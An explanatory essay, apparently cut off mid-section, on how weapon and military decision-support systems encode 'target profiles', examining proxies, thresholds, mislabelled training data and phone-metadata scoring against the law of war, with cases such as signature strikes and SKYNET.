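# Target profiles: how targeting algorithms define whom and what to attack, and whether those definitions can be checked and governed

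## What is a target profile?

A target profile is a condition, fixed in advance and defined by something a device can measure, that determines when a weapon applies force. A landmine is the simplest weapon that uses one. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under more than about 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under more than about 150 kg. Both detect weight, not soldiers or tanks. Anything that compresses the spring under the pressure plate far enough sets off the charge, whether it is an infantryman, a farmer or a cow.

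Newer systems do the same job with heat sensors, radar, cameras or telephone records. Some fire, while others only put a name or a building on a list for people to consider. In every case, somebody must first replace a human idea, such as "enemy vehicle" or "member of an armed group", with data that a machine can compare, and those data always only approximate the idea. States have discussed weapons of this kind since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, and "target profile" has become one of the terms they use.

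Richard Moyes set out the idea at length in an August 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. He defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. The profile is used in the second step of a sequence he calls "sensor, analysis, force". A sensor produces data about the surroundings, and the analysis compares those data with the profile. If they match, and nothing else in the system prevents it, the system applies force at that place and moment, without anyone looking at the sensor data first. In the mine, the plate is the sensor, the spring performs the analysis and the explosion is the force. A designer can build a profile into a spring as well as into software, so no computer is necessary.

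Moyes distinguishes such weapons from guns and ordinary bombs with a contrast he credits to the researcher Heather Roff. An artillery crew attacks a "where and when". A person has judged that an enemy position lies at certain coordinates and will still be there when the shell lands, so the shell needs no description of the position. The intelligence may be wrong or the gun may miss, but a person chose the place and time. A mine attacks a "what". Its users choose a type of thing, an area and a period, and later events determine what the mine strikes, and exactly where and when. Some guided missiles fall in between. An operator picks out a particular object on radar and the missile homes in on it, so a person has assessed the object, or at least its trace on a screen, but has not fixed the exact place of impact.

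Weapons that use target profiles appeal to armed forces because they can strike targets whose position their users do not know, faster than a crew could react, and for as long as the weapon stays active. But the commander has to know everything in the area that could set the weapon off, which a gunner never needed to know.

### Intended targets and things that match

Moyes draws this problem as two overlapping circles. One is the intended target set (T), the people or things that the humans behind the system mean to attack. The other (P) contains everything that matches the profile. Where they overlap, the weapon does what its users want. Something in P but not in T is a false positive, like the farmer on the mine, and something in T but not in P is a false negative, like a tank whose engine has gone cold when the weapon responds to engine heat. The device treats everything in P alike, and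 only the people who built or used it distinguish intended targets from unintended ones.

The circles overlap to very different degrees. A naval weapon that stores the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships may respond to very little else. The anti-personnel mine is at the other extreme. The anti-vehicle mine is more selective, because few things other than vehicles weigh 150 kg, but it is less selective than that figure suggests. In 2001 the British charity Landmine Action commissioned research on whether ordinary human movement could detonate such mines. According to a report in the *New Statesman*, which Article 36 quotes, researchers at Loughborough University found that a skipping child can easily press down with more than the 150 kg that commonly sets one off. The designers used weight as a proxy for "vehicle", meaning a measurable feature that stands in for something the device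 cannot measure directly. But a pressure plate actually measures downward force, and a small body can produce a lot of force by landing hard.

Designers can shrink P by narrowing the profile, but a very narrow profile misses intended targets whose signals differ slightly from the expected pattern, and it suits fewer situations. A crude profile catches more intended targets but also more things its users don't want to attack, so they have to be stricter about where they switch it on.

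The same profile can be tolerable in one place and disastrous in another. Moyes gives the case of a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. In a stretch of desert that holds only an armoured column, a match will almost always be an intended target. Now suppose the weapon fires once on a road with twenty vehicles, only one of them military, and each is equally likely to come within range first. Its chance of hitting the military vehicle is one in twenty. The profile is the same in both cases, but the base rate, the share of intended targets among everything the system examines, is different. The proportion of strikes that go wrong therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the profile, and a figure for a weapon's accuracy that leaves out the surroundings is not very informative.

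*Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), a podcast from the same organisation, describes a profile as a bundle of assumptions about the outside world that hold for a certain area and period and may fail beyond them. It gives the example of missile defence systems, which crews usually switch on for short periods, under tight control, to destroy incoming missiles with a particular radar signature. Even so, these systems have struck civilian aircraft that matched the profile.

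### Four forms of profile

The oldest form of target profile is a fixed physical condition, such as weight on a mine or a pull on a tripwire. Anyone can state the whole profile in a phrase and test it with simple equipment, but it is poor at telling things apart.

A stored signature describes a type of object as a particular sensor would detect it. Some anti-armour munitions store a pattern of heat and shape, some torpedoes store an acoustic pattern, and missile defences store a radar return, often together with a speed and a direction of travel. Engineers choose and record these characteristics, so in principle people can read what the weapon compares. Finding out what else shares the signature is harder. A 2010 legal commentary on the treaty against cluster munitions, which Moyes cites, names several munitions that work by heat and shape and says outsiders do not know what analysis, if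 any, compared their profiles with objects in common civilian use.

Some recognisers instead learn from examples. Suppose an army wants software that picks out tanks in aerial images. People first collect many images and label each one "tank" or "not tank". The labels they treat as correct are called the ground truth, even though some may be wrong. The software works on features, which are measurable properties of each example, such as length, engine temperature, or patterns of light and dark in the image. During training, a program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels as often as possible. The result is a model. For a new image *x*, the model returns a score, *s(x)*, usually between 0 and 1, that expresses how strongly the image resembles those labelled "tank". Somebody then picks a threshold *t*, and the system treats the image as a match whenever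 *s(x)* is at least *t*.

The mine fits the same formula. Its one feature is the force on the plate, and a designer set the threshold by hand rather than through training.

Suppose a hundred vehicles pass, ten tanks and ninety trucks. With the threshold at 0.9, the software marks six tanks and one truck as matches. With the threshold at 0.6, it marks nine tanks and twelve trucks, so more than half of its matches are wrong. Lowering the threshold, with no change to the model, produces fewer false negatives and more false positives. Nothing in the model determines which result is better. A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance that the vehicle is a tank only if someone has compared the scores with what the vehicles turned out to be and adjusted them to fit.

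Engineers who build a learned recogniser may be unable to write out its target profile. They know the labels, the examples and the threshold, but may not know which features of an image drive its score. Moyes points out that the system's false positives need not look anything like the intended target to a human eye, which makes it very hard to work out in advance what else falls inside P. Testing helps, but only with the kinds of object that the testers thought to include.

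The remaining form is a score computed from data about a person. The data come from records of whom somebody contacts, where they go and how they use a phone, rather than from sensor readings of the scene. Analysts call such a record of habitual movements, contacts and activities a pattern of life. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) give the example of software that flags somebody as a potential target if their pattern of life correlates with that of people the military already suspects. The comparison therefore relies on earlier suspicions. These are a weaker kind of label than "tank", because an engineer can settle what a vehicle is by inspecting it, and there is nothing comparable to measure for membership of an armed group.

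### Weapons that fire and software that suggests

Scores of this last kind mostly belong to systems that do not fire weapons. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat this as the standard definition and quote the United States Department of Defense's version as an example. They object that it is too broad, because it covers landmines and decades-old missile interceptors as well as the most sophisticated AI-enabled drones. That objection is fair for most debates, but the breadth is useful for studying target profiles because all these weapons share the same mechanism.

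The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, first published its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* in October 2025. The paper defines an autonomous weapon as one that strikes in response to its sensors and on the basis of a "generalized target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. It counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons and also includes certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until something matches their target profile.

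Governments have come close to the same idea in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Without that last clause, almost any weapon could fall outside the definition, because a person has nearly always set the parameters at some stage. Lundgren and Wood report that the group agreed in 2026 on a similar definition that also refers to loss of life.

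An AI decision-support system analyses data and gives the results to people. It may sort and flag information, forecast enemy movements, or recommend an action or a target. According to Blanchard and Bruun, a false identification by an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack unless something stops it, whereas one by decision-support software does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. Autonomous weapons operate during a mission, but decision-support software can be used much earlier, when staff draw up lists of targets.

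The same machine can fall into either category, depending on how a military configures it and the orders under which it operates. Blanchard and Bruun show this with the American Patriot air-defence system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects targets, and an operator decides whether to fire at them. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself.

The term "target profile" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. At the CCW in March 2019, a few months before Moyes's paper, the British government referred to limiting a machine's "target sets or profiles". The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses the term in a proposed treaty clause prohibiting autonomous weapons whose target profile represents a person. Moyes had proposed a similar prohibition among other rules, partly on moral grounds. Decision-support software is outside the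 scope of the ICRC's position paper. Strictly speaking, it is also outside Moyes's definition, which requires force to follow without any human evaluation of the sensor input.

There is still good reason to carry the idea over. Trade usage already crosses the boundary. A July 2019 article that Article 36 cites describes a weapon station for the United States Army that searches its field of view for "known target profiles" and highlights them for a human shooter to evaluate. More importantly, the software performs the same operation in both settings. It compares data with a condition that people set earlier and separates matches from everything else, so the two circles and the two kinds of error still apply. Blanchard and Bruun observe that both technologies can require people to fix general types or models of target well before deployment, even at the design stage.

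The two technologies differ in what happens after a match. The software proposes a particular person or building, which a reviewer can look at again, so the reviewer has a better chance of rejecting a false positive than the user of a mine does. How often reviewers do this is an empirical question. People tend to trust the output of automated systems over their own deliberation, a tendency known as automation bias. A reviewer who sees only what the software proposes is also poorly placed to notice what it missed. The analysis of the profile therefore applies to both technologies, but conclusions about the whole system may not. In the wider sense that covers both, a target profile is the set of conditions, expressed in data, under which a system applies force or marks something as a possible target.

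### The legal rules that bear on a profile

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its main rules appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC holds that they also bind states as customary law. IHL imposes duties on states, parties to the conflict and individuals, not machines, as the GGE on LAWS affirmed in its draft. The legal question about a profile is therefore whether the people who rely on it can still meet their legal duties.

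The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Nobody may attack a fighter who is surrendering or incapacitated by wounds or sickness. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. A civilian vehicle carrying troops to the front may therefore be a military objective during the journey but not an hour later.

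An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must make this judgement before the attack, based on the effects reasonably foreseeable at the time, including indirect ones.

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (the duty to verify). They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if they learn that the target is a civilian object or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian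 and military considerations.

Finally, Article 50 of the Protocol requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 sets the same presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. On the ICRC's reading, an attacker in doubt has to assess whether there are enough indicators to warrant an attack in the particular situation. A threshold puts every case on one side or the other, so whoever sets it also decides how the system will treat doubtful cases.

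## How does a military aim become something a computer can calculate?

Before someone sets a threshold, other people have already decided what the system should look for, which measurements represent it, which records serve as examples and what counts as a correct answer. Each of those decisions replaces one question with another that is easier to compute, and the final question can be very different from the original.

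Researchers who study commercial software use the term "problem formulation" for turning a broad aim into a task with defined inputs, outputs and a measure of success. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe this process at an American company where one of them spent six months as a data scientist. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers wanted to improve the quality of these "leads".

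Nobody could measure quality, so the staff agreed that a good lead was a person whom a dealer would finance. But few dealers told the company whom they financed. The staff knew that credit scores mattered a lot to dealers, and people in the trade believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financed. American law kept the company from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent, but the company had rough ranges for about a tenth of its leads. So the task changed from judging the quality of leads to predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500. For people close to that line, the models did little better than chance, and the company eventually halted the project. One business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one kind of low credit score from another.

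Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get finance, which stood in for quality. Each step was sensible given what the company had. They call the result a negotiated translation because it depended on the available data and what colleagues would accept, as well as on the original aim.

### From "weaken the enemy" to a box on a screen

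Political leaders and senior commanders might set the aim of weakening an enemy's ground force. Planning staff then turn that aim into a category of things to attack, in this case armoured vehicles of a known type. By this stage, they have set aside other ways to weaken the force, such as cutting off fuel, persuading crews to desert or negotiating. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue that Western targeting practitioners habitually set aside such alternatives, because they take for granted that the enemy fights, without asking why, and treat the enemy as a system of possible targets. The category of armoured vehicles also does not distinguish a tank leading an assault from one in a workshop without an engine.

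Engineers and intelligence analysts then look for proxies. A tank has a hull of certain dimensions, a turret with a certain outline, a hot engine and a strong radar reflection. These features go together for physical reasons. Armour is heavy, a heavy vehicle needs a powerful engine, and a powerful engine gives off heat, so a manufacturer would struggle to build a tank with none of these features.

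Engineers don't pick the features a learned model uses, and the model can learn the wrong ones. The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock gives a well-known example in *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), a University of Amsterdam interview about her doctoral thesis. A system that was very successful at telling wolves from dogs in photographs turned out to rely on the snow behind the wolves. If most of an army's tank pictures were taken on muddy training grounds, a model trained on them could similarly rely on the mud.

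Whether that happens depends on the data, which are mostly whatever the military already has. The sensors it bought and the flights it flew determine which places, seasons and camouflage patterns are included, and others are left out without anyone deciding to exclude them. Records also become outdated. In February 2026, American bombs hit an Iranian school and killed almost 200 people, including children. The Australian outlet Inside Story notes reports that the American intelligence databases on Iran may have been out of date. Its writer also thinks it possible that the targeting software worked as intended and that the United States accepted a high risk to civilians, so the cause remains uncertain. But if a database still lists a building under a former use, improving the model won't correct the record.

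Annotators next label each image with a category from a list that somebody else wrote. The United States Department of Defense used this method for Project Maven, a programme it announced in 2017 to extract intelligence from drone video. According to Lucy Suchman's *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025), workers labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, to form the first training data. An annotator may hesitate over a blurred shape, but if the only choices are "tank" and "not tank", the data will not record that hesitation. This loss is tolerable for tanks because somebody can find a sharper picture or go and look.

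Engineers and the officials who buy the system choose the measure of success. They usually hold back some labelled images from training and count how many the model labels correctly. Woodcock points out that this figure measures performance in a test environment, which may differ greatly from a battlefield. It also doesn't show whether destroying the vehicles would weaken the enemy. A measure that counts missed tanks and wrongly marked trucks equally also reflects a decision about how much each kind of mistake matters.

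The output is typically a box around part of an image, with a word and a number, such as "tank, 0.93". Interface designers decide how much else to show. The label omits the doubts from every earlier step. The operator may attack only an enemy tank, but no step has measured whether the tank belongs to the enemy. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed T-72, so the shape of the hull can't show which side a tank belongs to. It also can't show whether the crew wants to surrender. A commander has to get these facts from other sources, such as the positions of friendly units.

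That gap is serious, but people know about it and can plan for it, and the other steps in the chain are reasonably sound. In *Digital Targeting*, King (2024) views the practice more favourably than most of its critics do. He argues that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting, and that these uses deserve more attention than drone swarms. In his wartime case, from 2022 the United States Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI-processed data to help Ukraine's forces identify Russian targets, many of which artillery or rockets later hit. His other case is the British Army's organisation of mass COVID testing in Liverpool in 2020. In both cases, people could check the software's answer by other means, such as a laboratory test to confirm an infection or reconnaissance to confirm a column of Russian vehicles.

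### When a measurement captures the thing

Social scientists have long had terms for distinguishing between measuring well and measuring the right thing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these terms to the study of algorithms. A construct is an abstract idea that nobody can observe directly, and its operationalisation is the measurable stand-in. Construct validity concerns whether the stand-in captures the idea. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is a matter of degree and must be argued for with several kinds of evidence.

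They start with height, which is about as easy to measure as anything about a person. Each reading *ĥₙ* with a ruler equals the true height *h* plus some error *εₙ*:

*ĥₙ = h + εₙ*

If the errors lean neither way, the average of many readings approaches *h*. More readings help, and so does a better ruler.

No instrument measures socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, so a researcher might use income as a proxy. An artist with a large fortune and a small income would then rank too low, however accurately the income was measured. Better sensors and more data reduce random error in measuring a proxy, but they don't reduce the difference between the proxy and what it stands for. The measurements alone don't show how large that difference is.

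The amount *d* can also differ between groups of people. Some American health programmes looked for the patients with the greatest need of care by using software that predicted how much each patient would cost. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally ill patients with better access. In one such model, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black, although racial gaps in health in the United States would suggest a higher share.

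Researchers test for discriminant validity to find this problem, where a measurement has picked up some other construct. They can also check whether a proxy covers everything relevant to the construct (content validity), agrees with measures they already trust (convergent validity), and predicts related facts not used in the calculation (predictive validity). An army can run all of these tests on its tank recogniser. It can compare the results with radar, send someone to inspect the vehicles, check whether the "tanks" leave tank tracks, and find out whether tractors trigger the recogniser.

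Agreement between two measures is weak evidence of validity, however, if both share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, American software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend and counts a new arrest as reoffending. Some arrests are mistaken, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other software that relies on arrests, and the agreement would hide the problem. Checks like these are still far from routine. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a survey of how unfairness enters machine learning, describes protocols for testing validity during problem formulation as promising future work.

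### The same chain for "member of an armed group"

Suppose the enemy is an armed group whose fighters wear no uniform, and the planning staff's category is "members of the group". A man who goes out with the group's rifle every night is a member by any definition. It is harder to say whether the category includes the cook on the group's payroll, the clerk in a town it governs, the man who left last year, or the boy who carries messages because he is afraid to refuse. Lawyers, armies and the townspeople may disagree about who counts as a member, and could still disagree even if they knew everything about all five people.

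Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs essentially contested. They accept that people will still want to measure them, but ask designers to state which understanding they have chosen, because a dispute about values is hard to follow once it is expressed in mathematics. Defining a tank raises a milder version of this problem, since someone has to decide whether an armoured ambulance on the same chassis counts, but an army can settle that with a list of models. Someone who writes "member" into a specification takes a side in a dispute about who belongs to an armed group, perhaps without noticing.

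The proxies for membership are also weaker. Analysts may use telephone calls, visits to certain buildings or a shared address. But a man might call a local commander because he takes orders from him, because they are cousins, or because he sells him petrol. An analyst at the car-loan company had a similar complaint about his data: he thought people had about one reason for good credit and a thousand for bad credit, most of which the company could never record. Physics links a tank to its heat, but the link between membership and a phone call depends on local custom, family and trade, and may not hold in the next valley. People can also change their habits once they suspect that someone is tracking them, whereas tank crews can use decoys and camouflage but can't make the tank much lighter.

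So far, the second case has had the same problems as the first, only worse, but its labels add a different problem. Engineers can label a tank by inspecting the vehicle, which gives them evidence from outside the chain. A label of membership usually rests on earlier suspicions, often drawn from the same associations that the model will use. Passi and Barocas explain that when the training data and the test data contain the same mistakes, testing can show how well the model predicts the label but not when it is wrong about the person.

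Suppose analysts have labelled 1,000 people, 100 of them as members of a group. Thirty of those 100 are actually relatives and shopkeepers who often talk to members. Engineers train a model on half of the records and test it on the other half, and it reproduces every label. They report 100 percent accuracy, although three in ten of the people the model marks as members do not belong to the group. Collecting another 10,000 records labelled the same way would not reveal these errors.

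Suchman builds her criticism of algorithmic warfare on this point. She contrasts the engineers' "ground truth" with what she calls truths on the ground, the actual lives and relations of people in a place. She draws on Florian Jaton's 2017 paper, *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*. Jaton observes that engineers use a ground-truth database twice, first to extract the features an algorithm will rely on and then to judge how accurate the algorithm is. When the algorithm runs on new data, it applies and to some extent reproduces that database.

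Suchman therefore distinguishes how closely a weapon lands to the point its users chose from whether they had good reason to choose that point. Military talk of "precision" tends to conflate the two, but better guidance cannot supply the reason. One of the 38 categories used by Maven's annotators, "ISIS pickup truck", combines an object that a camera can record with a claim about who owns or drives it. Because the label combines the two, a test score that is high because the model finds pickup trucks may be mistaken for evidence that it finds ISIS.

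Investigating who died in an attack could in principle provide an outside check. Suchman cites the journalist Azmat Khan, who analysed more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan found that the military repeatedly failed to detect civilians and failed to investigate on the ground. On her own visits, she found that people lived very differently from how the files described. If a military records a dead shopkeeper as a fighter, his file can go back into the training data as a confirmed example of a fighter.

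An army sometimes has evidence that gives it sound labels for a narrower category, such as "person who launches rockets". It may capture a payroll, or film the same man launching rockets on several nights. A model for that narrower category would have a better basis. The problem returns if engineers train a model on these visible fighters and then use it to find members who do something else. The people an army already knows about are a selected group, and the pattern they share may be what got them noticed.

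Suchman's argument about what a test score can prove is therefore strong. She also claims that automated analysis reproduces and amplifies the classifications in its data. Jaton's point explains how it reproduces them, but showing that it amplifies them would require comparing attacks planned with and without the software, which Suchman's essay does not do.

### Human analysts simplify too

Much of this criticism would also apply to targeting done without computers. Intelligence analysts use checklists, indicators and standard categories from doctrine, and they too judge membership by association. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who launched Project Maven, said in 2021 that misidentified targets are the biggest cause of attacks on the wrong people. He called it a moral imperative to pursue the hypothesis that AI would identify targets better. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding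 with AI Systems* reports a similar view among supporters of the technology, who expect algorithms to apply the law more neutrally by overcoming human bias and error.

The history of targeting supports them on one point, since the simplification came long before the software. In the 1920s, supporters of air power hoped to defeat an enemy by systematically bombing its industry. During the Vietnam War, American forces scattered sensors in the jungles of Laos and fed the signals into computers to find North Vietnamese supply lines. In 1969 General William Westmoreland, then Chief of Staff of the US Army, predicted that computers would soon help forces locate, track and target an enemy almost instantly. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde judge the Laos programme mildly successful at best, and note that the enemy easily fooled the sensors. People, rather than a trained model, had chosen the proxy for "supply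 convoy", and the enemy learned to imitate it.

Militaries don't always use knowledge of local context even when they have it. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States and its allies sent out Human Terrain Teams to collect information about local culture. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that commanders largely set this work aside as remote surveillance took over, because it didn't fit how their organisations handled information. If they are right, algorithms are not the only reason context gets left out.

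Still, building the simplification into software makes a difference. Suppose two analysts each wrongly approve one case in ten, independently of each other. They will both approve the same wrong case only about once in a hundred, so requiring both to agree catches most of the errors. Running one fixed model twice on the same data catches none. Real analysts fall in between, since those who learned from the same manual will share some mistakes. But an analyst can also stop after noticing something that is on no list, such as a wedding in the courtyard, while a model can respond only to what is in its input data, and only in ways it has been trained to.

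Labour also used to limit how many people a bad rule could wrongly flag. If a rule wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members, analysts who apply it by hand to 200 suspects, half of them non-members, will wrongly flag one person. With software, applying the same rule takes so little labour that a military can try it on everybody. Among a million residents, nearly all of them non-members, it will wrongly flag almost 10,000.

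Uniformity also has advantages. A fixed model always gives the same answer to the same data, while tired people may not. Once engineers find a mistake, they can correct it everywhere at once, whereas retraining hundreds of analysts takes months and may not work. But finding a mistake requires labels from outside the chain. Engineers can get these for tanks, so consistency is mostly a gain there. They often can't get them for membership of an armed group, and then the model repeats errors that nobody can detect. Without an independent record of who belonged to the group, nobody can show whether software identifies members better or worse than analysts do, so Work's hypothesis can't be tested in the cases where it matters most.

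Woodcock doubts that this comparison is the right one to make. She told the Asser Institute, a centre for international law where she did part of her research, that asking whether algorithms perform as well as humans is "seriously flawed", because the law of war places its obligations on humans. She is right that a commander cannot fulfil a duty by pointing to a lower error rate. But if software did lead to fewer attacks on the wrong people, that would matter a great deal to the people spared, so it seems too quick to dismiss the question.

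In her thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, Woodcock (2026) argues that commanders may keep the power to decide while the software shapes the options they choose from. An officer who might have asked what was going on in a house now has to decide whether to accept a match. Woodcock identifies several effects. Facts reach the officer in a new context, as patterns that were statistically useful. Legal standards that call for qualitative judgement start to look like quantities. The categories themselves can also shift. If a system sorts people into "civilian" and "combatant" thousands of times, its users may gradually come to understand those words through the pattern the system has learned. A man of a certain age on a certain road could then start to look like a combatant because he resembles people the system has labelled that way.

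Only close study of officers' work could establish how far their thinking moves in this way. But even a small shift would have one legal consequence. Attacking the wrong person does not necessarily break the law of war, provided that the decision was reasonable given the information reasonably available at the time. Woodcock points out that a commander often cannot foresee the particular errors of an opaque system, so those errors may come to count as reasonable. A superior can ask an analyst why she read a file as she did and judge her answer, but if the reading came from a learned model, the commander may only be able to answer that the system usually performs well.

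## How is a person's behaviour turned into a target score?

A model that scores people uses a row of numbers for each person or phone. Engineers derive those numbers from records usually kept for another purpose. A mobile network, for instance, creates a record whenever a phone makes or receives a call, mainly for billing. The record typically includes both phone numbers, the time and length of the call, the identities of the SIM card and handset, and the mast that carried the signal. It does not include anything the callers said. Analysts call such data metadata.

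A single phone record reveals very little, but a few months of records show where a phone is at night, which days it travels and whom its owner calls on arrival, which makes a fair pattern of life. Intelligence staff can build one by hand for a single suspect by watching a house from a drone or going through a phone bill, while software can build one for every phone in a country.

Engineers then summarise each pattern as features. The number of masts a phone used in a week measures how much its owner travels, and the number of contacts already on a watch list measures association. Two disclosures give real examples. The Intercept (2015), an American news site, published slides from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. They mention people who swap SIM cards or handsets a lot, who only receive calls, or who make overnight trips. An Israeli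 investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), quotes a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals-intelligence unit. His examples include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Each has an incriminating explanation and several ordinary ones:

| Feature | Why a militant might show it | Who else might show it |
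|---|---|---|
| Frequent changes of SIM card or handset | To avoid surveillance | People who buy used phones, look for cheap tariffs or lose things in a war |
| Incoming calls only | A courier waits for instructions | People with no phone credit |
| Repeated trips between certain cities | To carry messages or money | Lorry drivers, traders, reporters |
| Frequent changes of address | To hide | Tenants and displaced families |
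| A messaging group shared with a known militant | They serve in the same unit | Cousins, neighbours, colleagues |

No analyst would treat any of these signs as proof on its own. The argument for the method is that few people show many of them at once, so a model that combines dozens of weak signs may identify targets even though no single sign can.

### How a model ranks people by similarity

Suppose an agency knows of a few couriers and measures three features: masts used per week, the share of calls that are incoming, and SIM cards used per year. The units differ, so engineers first restate each value *xⱼ* as its distance from the population's average *μⱼ*, in units of the typical spread *σⱼ*:

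*zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ*

The known couriers, let us say, average (3, 2, 3), which is far above normal on every feature. Engineers call this average point the centroid. The simplest model just measures how far everybody else is from it:

*d = √[(z₁ − 3)² + (z₂ − 2)² + (z₃ − 3)²]*

A farmer who seldom leaves his village and keeps one SIM card might be at (−0.5, 0, −1), a distance of 5.7. A reporter who travels constantly, takes calls from sources and carries several SIM cards might be at (2.5, 1, 2), a distance of 1.5. A real courier who works inside one town and never changes his SIM card might be at (0, 1, 0), a distance of 4.4. So the reporter ranks far above the courier. The arithmetic is correct, because the reporter does behave more like the known couriers, but none of the three columns records whether a person works for the group, which is what the agency wanted to know.

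More complex models can account for combinations of features. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each row, such as whether the phone used more than thirty masts and whether it made any outgoing calls. A random forest contains many such trees, each built from a random part of the data, and its score is in effect the share of trees that classify the row as "courier". It can learn that heavy travel matters only for phones that make no outgoing calls, which a plain distance can't express.

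Either way, the model has to compare the couriers with people who are not militants, and no agency has a verified list of such people. Engineers commonly take a random sample of the population and treat everyone in it as a non-militant, which is right for almost all of them if militants are rare. But if the model flags a militant hidden in the sample, that counts as a mistake, and if it flags an innocent man whom the agency wrongly labelled a courier, that counts as a success.

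The model will also always rank someone first, even if the agency has already arrested every courier in the country, and that person's score could still be high. The rank shows only that he resembles the examples more than other people do.

The people wrongly ranked near the top are fairly predictable. A fighter's brother shares his contacts, his house and perhaps his phone. A commercial courier moves like a clandestine one because the job is the same. Journalists ring commanders and travel to meet them. Where an armed group also governs, as Hamas did in Gaza, police officers and ministry staff talk to the same officials as its fighters. Only a different kind of evidence could distinguish these people from the group's members, because their contact with the group is real and more data about it may well make them look more like members.

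Feeding the results back into the data creates a further danger. Once the agency records the brother as a known militant, their cousins have two militants among their contacts instead of one, so their scores rise even though they have done nothing new.

### Signature strikes and military-age men

People can match behaviour to a pattern without a model. The best-known example is the American drone campaign in Pakistan and Yemen, where officials distinguished "personality strikes", against a person they had identified, from "signature strikes", against people whose names they did not know but whose behaviour fitted a pattern they associated with militants. The signature was in effect a target profile, and a person watching a screen judged whether someone's behaviour fitted it.

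State Department officials had complained that the CIA's criteria were far too loose, Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the *New York Times* in May 2012. They joked that the agency took "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp. Sceptics also pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bombmakers or farmers.

The same article reported that, according to several officials, the administration's death counts in effect treated every military-age male killed in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, because people found in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda figure, were probably up to no good. When the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published official casualty figures in July 2016, it denied that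 officials deemed all military-age men near a target to be combatants.

The reported practice was a rule for counting the dead and doesn't by itself show how anyone chose a target. It would still severely limit what anyone could learn from a strike. Suppose a missile kills ten men, four of them militants. The rule records ten militants and no civilians, so a signature that was right about four of the men appears to have been right about all ten. The only errors that remain visible are the deaths of women, children and men later shown to be civilians. The rule also reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

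It is hard to say how often phone data supplied the signature. The Intercept reports that American drone strikes killed many hundreds of civilians and unidentified alleged militants, and that phone patterns may have marked some of them as targets. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in May 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but gave no numbers.

### SKYNET: 55 million phones and seven couriers

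The most detailed public record of a system that scores people is a set of NSA slides from June 2012 about a programme called SKYNET. The analysts had a few phones that they believed belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and wanted to find other phones whose owners behaved the same way. They scanned about 55 million "selectors" that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left the Afghanistan-Pakistan region. Each selector identifies a phone or SIM card, so the number of people was probably different.

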